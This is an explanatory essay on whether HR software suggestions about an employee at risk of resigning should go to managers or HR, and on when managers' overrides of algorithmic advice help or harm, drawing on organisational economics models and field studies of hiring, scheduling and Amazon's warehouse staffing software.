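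A US study found a similar pattern when a retail chain moved in the opposite direction, transferring hiring from store managers to head office. The chain made the change in stages, so *Who Should Select New Employees, Headquarters or the Unit Manager?* (Deller and Sandino, 2020) could compare stores that had switched with stores that had not. Deller told Knowledge at Wharton that central hiring had no average effect on store sales, monthly turnover or how long employees stayed. In busy stores, though, employees stayed longer when head office chose them. In stores with many repeat customers or an unusual local market, central hiring did not have this benefit and could increase turnover.

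The two studies found different average effects, perhaps because the companies' managers and HR departments differed in quality. The US chain didn't choose at random which stores switched first, so its results are less certain. But both studies suggest that the best arrangement depends on what the manager knows and how much time they have.

This probably applies to resignation alerts too. Ana's manager is more likely to handle an alert about her well if the team is small, the workload is manageable and the company rewards managers for keeping people. 125 managers will probably also respond less consistently than five HR professionals. Those differences matter little when managers only talk to employees, but more when the response involves pay.

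Alerts differ from hiring, however, because a store manager has usually never met the applicants, whereas Ana's manager has worked with her for years. Ana's manager therefore has more useful knowledge about her, but also a larger conflict of interest, because the manager may be the reason she would leave.

### Suggestions that cut across several teams

Deciding whether to send a suggestion to Ana's manager or to HR is harder when it affects more than one team. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* shows how this problem arose at a large US online clothing retailer, which the researchers call AlgoCo, though the software there planned stock, not personnel decisions. One of the researchers worked at the company unpaid as a programme manager for ten months and returned a year later for another month.

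AlgoCo assigned its buyers by type of clothing. One buyer might choose 20,000 pieces of men's denim, with targets for profit, revenue and the share of clothes that customers kept. Data scientists built software that recommended styles and quantities to each buyer. It took seconds to do calculations that had taken weeks, and the buyers readily adopted it.

The data scientists and buyers then discovered that the recommendations depended on how the company divided up the jobs. When they ran the software for a whole team at once, it predicted better results than the buyers' separate plans added together. Separate plans could miss styles that complemented each other, or clothes that fell between two buyers' categories. The company had divided the work this way to keep each person's workload manageable, without considering whether it produced the best stock.

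The data scientists proposed to "roll up the leaf node", which meant running the software one level higher in the organisation chart. A group of buyers would then review a plan for the whole team, without individual targets. The manager of the plus-size team agreed to try this. Executives and data scientists recognised that it would change who was accountable for each decision, since a buyer would no longer have an individual target, such as one for denim, to answer for. A year later, AlgoCo had still not fully reorganised the department.

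The better results were the software's own predictions, not actual sales. The study covers only one department, in a company whose staff were used to algorithms, and the researchers note that an ethnography cannot show what caused the changes.

The same problem could easily arise with personnel suggestions. Suppose Ana's team and another team each have one place on the mentoring programme. Mentoring would lower Ana's risk of resigning by 8 percentage points and her colleague Carla's by 6. In the other team, it would lower one person's risk by 3 points and another's by 1. If the software makes a separate suggestion to each manager, the places go to Ana and the first person in the other team, for a total reduction of 11 points. If it considers both teams together, they go to Ana and Carla, for a total of 14. At $50,000 per resignation, the joint plan would save an expected $1,500 more.

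The second manager has no reason to agree, because their team would lose its place and might also lose an employee. Ana's manager can't order the other team to give up the place. HR can propose the exchange because it sees both teams, but unless HR controls the programme, the decision belongs to whoever is in charge of both managers. The suggestion should therefore go to that person, with an explanation of what each team would gain or lose.

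## The economics of who should hold the decision right

After Ana's alert goes to her manager, the company still has to choose who decides what to do about it. HR could decide after asking the manager for information, the manager could decide alone, or the company could let the software's suggestion stand. Economists studied this choice long before HR dashboards existed, mostly in cases where superiors and subordinates have partly different aims. They found that who holds the decision right affects what people bother to find out, so a company can't simply give the right to whoever knows most today.

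### Authority on paper and in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Suppose HR must approve anything the company does for Ana, and her manager requests a place for her on the mentoring programme. An HR professional who knows nothing about Ana can refuse, but any alternative would be a guess and probably worse. HR therefore approves the request, and the manager has real authority without formal authority.

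Subordinates gain real authority when their superior is responsible for too many people to look into each case. Urgency has the same effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior checks a proposal until the chance of finding something better no longer justifies the delay, so she checks less when time is short. The five-day limit for objecting to a pay review request therefore makes the request more likely to go through unread.

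Software can gain real authority in the same way. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues this can happen when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, says people's approval is meaningful only if they can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and override the recommendation or pass it to someone else.

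### Why the decision right makes people investigate

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal and an agent, here HR and Ana's manager, who may each find out what the possible actions would achieve. It uses these symbols:

- B is the company's benefit from the best action for the company, and b is the manager's benefit from the action the manager likes most.
- α is the share of B that the company gets from the manager's favourite action, and β is the share of b that the manager gets from the company's best action.
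- E is the probability that HR finds out what the actions would achieve, and e is the same probability for the manager.

Each side learns everything or nothing. Raising the probability of learning takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. A side that has learned nothing accepts the other's proposal. The manager's pay does not depend on the result, and nobody can write down in advance which action would be right.

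If HR holds the decision right, the company's expected benefit, before the cost of HR's own effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If the manager holds it, the benefit is

e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

When HR decides, the manager's findings count only if HR has found nothing, so they are worth (1 − E)b to the manager. When the manager decides, the findings always count. Without them the manager would accept any proposal from HR, so the findings are worth (1 − βE)b. This is more than (1 − E)b whenever the two sides disagree at all, because β is then below 1.

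Suppose the best action for Ana is worth $4,000 to the company, as mentoring was in the earlier example. HR has a 50% chance of finding it, α is 0.8 and β is 0.4. Suppose also that the manager's costs of effort make e equal to 1 − E when HR decides and 1 − βE when the manager decides, which gives 50% and 80%. The company's expected benefit is then $2,800 if HR decides and $2,960 if the manager does. Without the manager's extra effort, letting the manager decide would bring the company only $2,600, which is $200 less than if HR decided, because the manager sometimes picks an action that suits the manager better than the company.

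The result depends on how far the two sides agree. If the manager's favourite action were worth half as much to the company as the best one, the company would gain $2,500 if HR decided and $2,000 if the manager did. The two arrangements are equally good when α is about 0.73. These figures are for a fixed level of HR effort. In the full model, HR investigates less when the manager decides, because its findings are then used only if the manager has none.

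The decision right also affects what the manager tells HR. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from helping the superior investigate only if β is greater than e. In the example, β is 0.4 and e is 0.5 when HR decides, so Ana's manager would rather not mention the closed project, in case HR uses the information to choose something else. A manager who holds the decision right does not face this risk and so has no such reason to withhold information.

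For some decisions, the company and the manager already know the options, so effort hardly matters and the decision right makes a difference only when they disagree. If the manager holds it, the company loses (1 − α)B and the manager gains (1 − β)b. A company should therefore delegate decisions that matter little to it and a lot to the manager, such as when to hold a career conversation. It should keep the decision on a pay rise that other engineers will cite. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms usually centralize decisions that affect other divisions, such as bargaining with unions.

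All this requires the manager to believe that the decision will stand. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate, so a company can only promise to respect a manager's decisions. If HR reverses the first two decisions Ana's manager makes, the manager has little reason to investigate the third. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior should have slightly too many subordinates, because then she cannot interfere much. They note that promising to spend less time supervising would work better still, but nobody would believe her.

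### When the manager already knows more than HR

Ana's manager watched the project close, so he or she does not need to investigate it. HR could then keep the decision right and just ask the manager. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating to the better-informed person is better than asking them, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the principal (here, HR).

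Suppose the right pay rise for Ana is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $6,000. Her manager knows the right amount but wants to give her $1,000 more, because the money comes from a central budget. If the manager decides, the rise is always $1,000 too high. If HR decides without asking the manager, its best choice is $3,000, which is wrong by $1,500 on average.

HR can't ask the manager for the right amount and subtract $1,000, because the manager would expect this and add another $1,000. If nobody can check the manager's answer, only a vague one is believable. Here, the manager can credibly say whether the right amount is below or above $1,000, and HR then gives $500 or $3,500. If the right amount is exactly $1,000, the manager would like Ana to have $2,000, which is equally far from $500 and $3,500, so the manager has no reason to lie when the right amount is lower or higher. HR's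 average error falls to about $1,080, which is still worse than letting the manager decide.

If the manager wanted to add more than $1,500, HR couldn't believe any answer the manager gave and would do better to guess. The more uncertain HR is, the more bias it should accept from the manager. This fits the trial of hiring by store managers, where local decisions worked better when managers' incentives matched the company's.

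An intermediary can change who should hold the decision right. Dessein shows that in some cases the principal should delegate to someone whose aims lie between the principal's and the manager's, such as the manager's own manager. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a case in which the person at the top should keep the decision but hear from a junior through a senior with the opposite bias. An HR professional who wants to save money might play that role by passing on a generous manager's request to the head of the department.

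HR's strongest claim to the decision was that it treats similar cases alike, but *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) shows that local decisions can be better even when consistency is extremely important. As the need for consistency grows, managers communicate more honestly with each other but less honestly with head office. HR therefore can't assume that it will get the facts it needs to be consistent. This argument is weaker for pay, because HR can look up most of those facts itself.

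### When software could make the decision

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a principal who can let a human agent or an AI decide. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the principal is more likely to let the human decide if the principal also needs the human to make an effort to learn what each choice would bring.

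A simplified version of the argument replaces HR's E in the earlier formulas with s, the probability that the software identifies the best action for the company. The rest of the time, the software makes no suggestion. If its suggestions are binding, the manager's findings count only when it makes none. If the manager decides, the company uses the software's suggestion only when the manager has learned nothing. The table keeps the other numbers from the earlier example.

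| s | Manager's chance of finding out if software is binding | Company's benefit if software is binding | Manager's chance of finding out if manager decides | Company's benefit if manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | $2,848 | 92% | $3,008 |
| 50% | 50% | $2,800 | 80% | $2,960 |
| 80% | 20% | $3,328 | 68% | $3,200 |

Better software reduces the manager's effort in both arrangements, because the company needs the manager's own findings less often. When s rises from 20% to 50%, the company's benefit falls, even before it pays for the improvement. The manager saves some time, which the table leaves out. The manager should decide while s is below 70%. Above that, the software is good enough to make up for the lost effort.

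Athey and colleagues find that a company that needs human effort may invest less in the AI's reliability, or choose an AI that may be biased, because a manager who dislikes the software's usual suggestion has more reason to look for something better. If β were 0.2 instead of 0.4 in the middle row, the manager's chance of finding out would rise from 80% to 90% when the manager decides. But managers who were deliberately given poor suggestions might stop reading them, a possibility this simple model rules out.

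The argument is weaker for things managers learn anyway. Ana's manager would notice that she was restless with or without a dashboard, but might stop asking why if the software always supplied a reason.

The 2020 paper models Aghion and Tirole's trade-off between control and the effort to learn, with an AI as one of the possible decision-makers. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on AI and workplace design and wrongly concluded that no formal model extends Aghion and Tirole's framework to AI, despite describing the 2020 paper elsewhere in the review as a formal model of how much authority a firm should delegate to AI. The claim might hold for the 14 reviewed papers that deal with decision authority, but not for the field. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), published two months after the review, also builds on Aghion and Tirole, and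 models a company that keeps adjusting the AI's authority as it learns how well the AI performs.

### When overrides improve decisions

Whether managers should be free to override the software depends on which cases they pick. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer a pay review, and suppose the company can later establish which answer was correct. Let O be the number of overrides and q the share of them in which the software was wrong. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong suggestion always gives a correct decision, and overriding a correct one always gives a wrong decision. The number of correct decisions therefore changes by

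qO − (1 − q)O = O(2q − 1)

Suppose the software is right in 75 of 100 cases and managers override it in 20. If 8 of those overrides correct a mistake and 12 introduce one, 71 decisions are correct. If 12 correct a mistake and 8 introduce one, 79 are correct. Overrides improve accuracy if more than half of them correct a mistake.

This test is harder than it looks because the software is wrong in only 25% of cases. Managers who picked 20 cases at random to override would have a q of 0.25 and bring the total down to 65. To raise the total, they have to find cases where the software is wrong more than twice as often as usual. If the software were right in 95 of 100 cases, they would have to find cases where it is wrong more than ten times as often as usual.

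With more than two options, a manager can reject a bad suggestion and still choose badly. Suppose a manager makes O overrides, the software was wrong in a share q of them, and in those cases the manager's alternative is right with probability r. The overrides then change the number of correct decisions by O(qr − (1 − q)), so they help only if q is above 1/(1 + r). If r is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.59, so a manager with a q of 0.6 would barely improve on the software.

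### When one mistake costs more than another

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equal. Let G be the cost of the software's mistake that an override avoids, and L the cost of the mistake it introduces if the software was right. The override is worthwhile on average if

qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (L + G)

If both mistakes cost the same, the limit is one half again.

The two costs differ greatly for a pay rise. Suppose a rise costs $3,000 and a resignation $50,000, as before, and that granting a rise is correct only if it would prevent a resignation. An unnecessary rise then wastes $3,000, while refusing a rise that would have kept someone costs $47,000, the cost of the resignation minus the $3,000 saved. To break even, a manager who overrides the software must therefore be right at least 94% of the time when refusing a rise it suggests, but only 6% of the time when granting one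 it advises against.

| 20 overrides | q | Correct decisions out of 100 | Gain or loss for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing suggested rises | 0.6 | 79 | −$340,000 |
| Granting rises against advice | 0.4 | 71 | +$340,000 |

The company can thus make the correct decision more often and still end up much worse off. In the table, rises are assumed to keep 8 of the 20 employees, which is a lot for a company where 12% of staff leave in a year. But the conclusion would be the same if they kept only 2. Refusing all the rises would then cost the company $40,000, and granting them all would gain it the same amount.

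This does not mean that managers should hand out rises freely, because Ana's manager might soon request one for everybody, including people whom a rise would not influence. The company also can't observe q directly and would need a trial to estimate it, as it would for the effect of any action.

### Four ways to share the decision

A company can restrict overrides without banning them.

| Arrangement | If the manager disagrees with the software | Main advantage | Main danger |
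|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The manager's choice stands | The manager has good reason to investigate | The manager favours their own interests, or accepts everything unread |
| Override with a stated reason | The manager's choice stands, with a written explanation | The company can learn where the software fails | Managers accept bad suggestions to avoid the writing |
| Second person's approval | The manager's choice stands only if someone else agrees | It stops some bad overrides | It stops some good ones too, and managers may give up trying |
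| Binding, with exceptions | The software's suggestion stands unless an exception applies | The company treats similar cases alike | Managers stop looking for anything the exceptions don't cover |

A dashboard that only advises suits Ana's career conversation, because her manager knows a lot and a mistake would do little harm. For decisions where the manager's aims differ more from the company's, requiring the manager to state a reason is a mild restriction. Writing "her project closed and she wants a new one" takes a minute and gives HR a fact the database lacks. But if HR regularly used these explanations to reverse decisions, managers would start giving the reasons HR likes to hear.

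Approval by a second person is harder to assess. Suppose the 20 overrides with a q of 0.6 go to a reviewer who accepts 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. About 10 good overrides and 2 bad ones get through, and correct decisions rise to about 82, compared with 79 without the reviewer. But if the extra work of seeking approval halves the number of overrides that managers propose, good and bad alike, the total is just under 79, which is no better than without the reviewer.

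Theoretical results are also mixed. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the principal's and agent's aims are in extreme conflict. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds, by contrast, that a veto is better if it deters the agent from poor proposals he would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are common enough. In the example, if managers still proposed all 12 good overrides but only 2 of the 8 bad ones, correct decisions would rise to 84. An employer therefore has to track which overrides managers stop proposing once approval is required, as well as which ones the reviewer rejects.

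The company can also let the manager act first and have a superior review the decision later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Because undoing a decision is expensive, the superior steps in only when a lot is at stake, and the manager keeps most of the motivation to investigate. This would work for a place on a training course but badly for a pay rise, which is hard to take back.

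If the suggestion is binding, the choice of exceptions matters. Ball and Gao (2024) analyse which decisions a principal should allow an agent who must first gather information. A cap limits the effect of the agent's bias towards high decisions. A gap in the middle of the permitted range can also help, because it stops an uninformed agent from settling for a safe compromise. For example, the company might allow Ana's manager to give her either nothing or between $3,000 and $5,000. A manager who is unsure whether pay is the problem then can't settle on $1,500, and has more reason to ask her. In some cases the principal should also permit one very high option, which the agent would choose only after learning that the situation is exceptional.

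Wrongly adding a pay review has different consequences from wrongly refusing one, which suggests different rules for the two kinds of override. Ana's company could let managers request reviews the software hasn't suggested, within a fixed budget, but require a reason and HR's agreement before they refuse one it has suggested. Requiring HR's agreement would protect employees whose managers don't want to help them, and the budget would stop generous managers from requesting a rise for everyone.

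### Advice for managers who only partly follow it

Unless the software's recommendations are binding, some managers will ignore good suggestions and others will follow bad ones. A supplier who designs the software as if everyone obeyed it may therefore make decisions worse. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies that measured humans alone, algorithms alone and the two together. The combination did best in only 16.

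In their model, the software can recommend "yes", recommend "no" or stay silent, and a recommendation never pushes a manager towards the opposite answer. Managers who follow the recommendation are as accurate as the software, and the rest are as accurate as they would have been anyway. If managers are no more likely to follow good advice than bad, a recommendation changes the share of correct decisions by

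c × (accuracy of the software − accuracy of the manager alone)

where c is the share of managers who follow it. Suppose half of Ana's company's managers follow suggestions. On pay, the software is right in 75% of cases and managers alone in 55%, so a suggestion raises accuracy by 10 points. On work assignments, the software is right in 70% of cases and managers alone in 85%, so a suggestion lowers accuracy by 7.5 points. The software should make suggestions about pay and leave managers to think about assignments themselves.

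McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment. Each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from a randomly chosen algorithm. Participants did best with an algorithm that was designed assuming people follow advice only when they are unsure. They outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm alone. Managers making real decisions may not see a gain of the same size.

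The experiment also suggests that, to give useful advice, a model should be trained to identify where managers go wrong rather than to predict who will resign. This training requires records of decisions managers made without suggestions. An employer has to collect these records before it switches on the suggestions, or keep withholding suggestions in some cases.

When the suggestion is an amount, managers often settle somewhere between it and their own first idea. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, describe this as a weighted average:

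final amount = (m + wS) / (1 + w)

where m is the amount the manager had in mind, S is the suggestion and w is the manager's trust in the suggestion relative to their own judgment. Suppose the company wants Ana to get $3,000, her manager has $1,000 in mind, and w is 1. A suggestion of $3,000 leads to a rise of $2,000. To get $3,000, the software would have to suggest $5,000.

The manager may also ask a personal AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, the assistant would suggest $2,000, and the manager would trust it as much as the HR software. The HR software's best suggestion is then about $5,310, which leads to a rise of about $3,150 if the manager doesn't ask the assistant and $2,770 if they do. No single suggestion gives $3,000 in both cases.

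Liu and Sinchaisri ran an online forecasting game with 69 people who received advice from different sources. When participants had advice from both a company AI and a personal one, they still gave their own first judgment about a third of the weight. Exaggerating advice to offset the personal AI's error, without accounting for people's first judgments, reduced the average error but did not eliminate it.

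Exaggerating suggestions is a bad idea for a real HR department. The formula assumes the manager's trust is fixed, but a manager who discovered the inflation would trust the suggestions less. Another manager might follow the suggestion exactly and request $5,000. Showing Ana's manager what engineers in her grade earn would be better, because it could change the $1,000 they had in mind without misleading them.

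## When managers follow the advice and when they override it

Ana's manager may reject the suggested pay review because Ana seems content with her salary. If the choice is yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overrides like this improve decisions overall only if the software was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Few employers know whether their managers meet that standard. The best evidence comes from hiring, where recruiters who often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner.

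### Job tests at 15 firms

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, which they could not name but compare to data entry, grading standardised tests or call-centre work. Employees worked alone and had essentially one task. Half of those who had left by the end of the study had stayed 99 days or less. The firms had paid for weeks of training, so keeping people longer was worth a lot to them.

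Applicants filled in an online questionnaire on their computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behaviour in various work situations. The test's vendor had compared earlier applicants' answers with how they later performed, and its algorithm used the results to rate each new applicant green, yellow or red. About 48% were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

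Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without the test because the firms introduced it at different locations at different times. The researchers adjusted for the location, the month of hiring, local unemployment and each location's trend. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to stay at least a year. The benefit grew over time, perhaps because recruiters needed practice with the ratings. These firms chose to buy the test, so others might gain less from it.

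### How often recruiters overruled the test

The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. They compared only applicants whom the same recruiter was considering at the same location in the same month. The measure is

exception rate = number of exceptions / largest number possible with those applicants and vacancies

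Suppose a recruiter has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for two vacancies, and hires one green and one yellow. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of four greens, which makes four exceptions. The most exceptions the recruiter could have made is 16, by hiring both reds ahead of the eight others. The exception rate is 4 divided by 16, or 25%, close to the actual average of 22%. Without this division, recruiters with many applicants would seem to overrule the test more often because they had more people to turn down.

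The 445 recruiters' exception rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days out of 99. According to Hoffman and colleagues, a firm whose recruiters were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its new employees about 15% longer than one whose recruiters were all at the 90th.

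The test also had much less benefit at locations with frequent exceptions. Introducing it lengthened employment by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

### Why the applicants have to be similar

A recruiter at a hard-to-reach office might have few good applicants and hire many yellow ones. If people at that office also quit sooner because of the commute, the recruiter's exceptions will look harmful even if each one was right. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared recruiters at the same location and adjusted for the number of applicants, the share hired and the share rated each colour. They also averaged each recruiter's exception rate over many months, so that one month with unusually weak green applicants would matter less.

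The data showed who started work but not who had received an offer, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant declined would seem to have overruled the test. The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as people hired, which covered 84% of hires, and the result held. Some green applicants may still have refused offers in these cases, but recruiters were much less likely to have run out of them.

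The nearest thing to a check on individual exceptions was a comparison between applicants whom recruiters passed over but hired in a later month and the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This comparison may be too hard on the recruiters, because the passed-over applicants they eventually hired were probably better than the ones they never hired.

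Nobody randomly gave some recruiters more freedom than others, so the study can't show what would happen if a firm banned exceptions. Suppose one recruiter makes 5 exceptions, 4 of them right, and another makes 30, of which 10 are right. A ban would prevent 20 mistakes by the second recruiter but also block 10 good decisions. For the first recruiter, it would prevent 1 mistake and block 4 good decisions. A limit on the number of exceptions could restrain the second recruiter without affecting the first.

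### What length of employment leaves out

Recruiters might have been making exceptions for people who would leave sooner but work faster, which could have benefited the firm. Hoffman and colleagues checked this using output per hour, such as the number of calls handled, for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant, and it was precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain.

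But green applicants were also no more productive than red ones. The test apparently predicted who would stay, but little about how fast they would work. Output per hour also doesn't measure whether a call-centre worker solved the customer's problem, so these data can't show whether a recruiter was right to pick yellow applicants for their patience.

The recruiters also had different information from Ana's manager. They relied on a CV and an interview, and generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private information may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. They cite research by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, which found that managers' discretion over performance management was valuable in a highly skilled service profession.

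The test was a questionnaire with three possible results, and the study predates current AI. Newer software can use far more information about a person, which leaves fewer mistakes for a manager to find. But it can also produce fluent advice when a fact is missing or wrong, and the manager's knowledge matters more in those cases. The study is a good reason to worry about a manager who overrules the software all the time, but a weak reason to forbid Ana's manager from overruling it once.

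### Work schedules and stock

Managers who change work schedules seem to do better than the recruiters. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022), in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, studied what happens when people adjust the output of forecasting and scheduling software. The same three researchers wrote a chapter of Kwon (2024), *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, about an AI tool that forecasts how busy a store will be and schedules its staff. Managers could raise the store's labour productivity by overriding the tool. This is the opposite of the result for the job tests, but it does not mean that most of the managers' changes helped.

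Another chapter of the thesis points to one possible reason. Kwon and Raman argue that inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often. Software that matches staffing closely to the expected number of customers may give someone an early shift one week and a late one the next. A store manager who knows that this person takes a child to school can swap two shifts, and more people may then show up for work than under the software's schedule.

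*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, finds that managers can improve forecasts by overriding the model when there is little historical data or the environment is very uncertain. Their overrides can do harm when other people pressure them or when their incentives differ from the company's.

Both conditions could apply to Ana. If her company has just created her job category, the model has few past employees like her to learn from, and her manager's opinion deserves more weight. But if a department head is pressing managers to keep pay down, her manager may refuse to request a review for reasons that have nothing to do with Ana.

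Managers seem to have some sense of when to override a recommendation, even without explicit information on how well the model is performing. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers without that information were more likely to override stocking recommendations for parts with volatile demand, and their decisions improved the results for those parts. But the odds of an override were only 5.71% higher for volatile parts. If managers overrode 20% of recommendations for stable parts, they would have overridden about 21% for volatile ones, so they overrode only slightly more often where it was most useful.

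A more accurate prediction may not lead to a better decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found in a large field experiment that better forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits. Likewise, Ana's manager might be right that she won't resign this year but still be wrong to refuse the pay review if Ana is underpaid and her colleagues know it.

### Why managers ignore good advice

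Some managers ignore advice because they look at different figures from the ones the software uses. *Believing in Analytics* examined how managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, responded to software that recommended clearance prices. The managers could see stock and sales more easily than revenue, which the software was meant to increase. They followed the recommendations more often after two interventions drew their attention to revenue.

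Ana's manager sees the team's deadlines every day but probably never sees what a resignation costs. Showing the $50,000 estimate next to the suggestion might make the manager take the suggestion more seriously. It would also make an unnecessary pay review easier to justify, so the alert should also show the cost of a pay rise.

Early mistakes by the software can do lasting damage. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that demand planners react more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than to those from traditional models. John Aloysius explains that people expect more of AI because they know it has large data sets and complex algorithms. The same research found that planners adjust forecasts less as the algorithm improves, which suggests they can notice the improvement.

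Planners get enough forecasts to notice how reliable they are, but Ana's manager sees only about two alerts a year. The company could tell managers from the start that about a third of alerts are right, so that two false ones would not surprise them.

### Amazon's staffing software

In 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents about software that moves warehouse workers between tasks. The tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and identifies workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones (Shopifreaks, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*, 2026). The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year, or about $28 an hour, so the projection probably just multiplies the hours by the cost of labour. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said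 they came from hypothetical models.

*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon had planned to extend its staffing systems to dozens of sites in North America. One of them, DOPLERS, calculates how many people each area needs, and another tracks where support workers have signed in. But internal Slack messages showed some managers ignoring the recommendations, asking engineers to switch off automatic controls, and finding ways around them.

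Some of the managers' reasons were about things the software apparently missed. They said it overreacted to a brief fall in the number of packages, recommended cutting staff who would soon be needed again, and took people away from urgent work. Workers could not take on new tasks while the systems were synchronising, and managers could not give idle workers something else to do. One manager said the automatic moves left packages circulating through the building when staff should have processed them the first time.

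Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a message from another manager, who asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is 6 foot 3 and weighs 250 pounds, was "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67 and less than 5 feet tall. The manager may have watched both of them work and known which was faster. But the message mentions only their size and Henrietta's age, so a manager who had never watched them could have written it out of prejudice. Records of how quickly each of them did the task would show which it was.

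Some managers also wanted to keep more workers in their area to maintain its productivity, according to IT之家. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers especially distrusted the software when it seemed likely to leave their own area short of workers. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses were overstaffed and that managers had altered time records to hide hours. A manager who keeps three spare workers just in case protects that area's figures but harms another area.

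Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations were necessary but not sufficient, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best models unless the system enforced its output. One of their measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual interventions by managers, and their plans included limits on how far a manager could depart from a recommendation. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to one document. Soon after an early attempt at enforcement began, a manager asked for it to be switched off and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager replied that enforcement was off for now.

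Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its story was wrong. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software only gave them better information. It said some of the quotations came from an early planning document, and that the Slack channel had just a few managers in it and existed to collect feedback. Amazon also said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that it would refine the system before using it more widely.

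The documents and the reply do not necessarily conflict, because managers can have the final say during a test while the company plans to take it away later. The reports are good evidence of the reasons managers give and of what some planners at Amazon wanted. They are weak evidence of how often managers disagreed with the software, because they do not establish how many managers overrode it or what share of its recommendations they rejected, and feedback channels attract complaints.

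According to one document, Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow its recommendations. This is partly right, because when a manager keeps six people in an area and the software recommended four, nobody finds out how four would have coped. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, nobody would find out how the manager's choice would have worked. Amazon could instead enforce the recommendations in randomly chosen shifts, allow overrides in the others, and compare how many packages the warehouses handled and how many left late.

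Overrides would fall if managers stopped hoarding workers, but also if they stopped correcting mistakes or found better ways to hide what they were doing, so meeting a target of fewer overrides would not show which had happened. As Shopifreaks points out, Amazon was asking managers to trust the software's decisions while holding them accountable for the results.

The system's speed also limits how much a manager can really decide. The software checks staffing about 200 times in a ten-hour shift. A manager who looked into every recommendation would do nothing else, so in practice most would take effect unexamined or the manager would ignore them in bulk. Ana's manager gets only two alerts a year and can reasonably be expected to look into both.

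### Managers who accept too much

Managers who accept nearly every recommendation can do as much harm as those who override too many. If the software is right in 75 of 100 cases and managers accept 95 of its suggestions, they accept at least 20 wrong ones. An employer therefore learns little from a high acceptance rate without knowing how often the software is right.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied whether they had help from an AI and how good it was. Recruiters with the better AI assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and more often simply chose the candidate the AI recommended. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

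This is automation bias, and it fits the economic argument that better software gives people less reason to investigate. But the AI in the experiment was much weaker than today's, and the recruiters would never have to work with the people they chose.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs with help from simulated AI models, some of which were biased towards candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with an unbiased model, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the model was biased towards one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be influenced by them.

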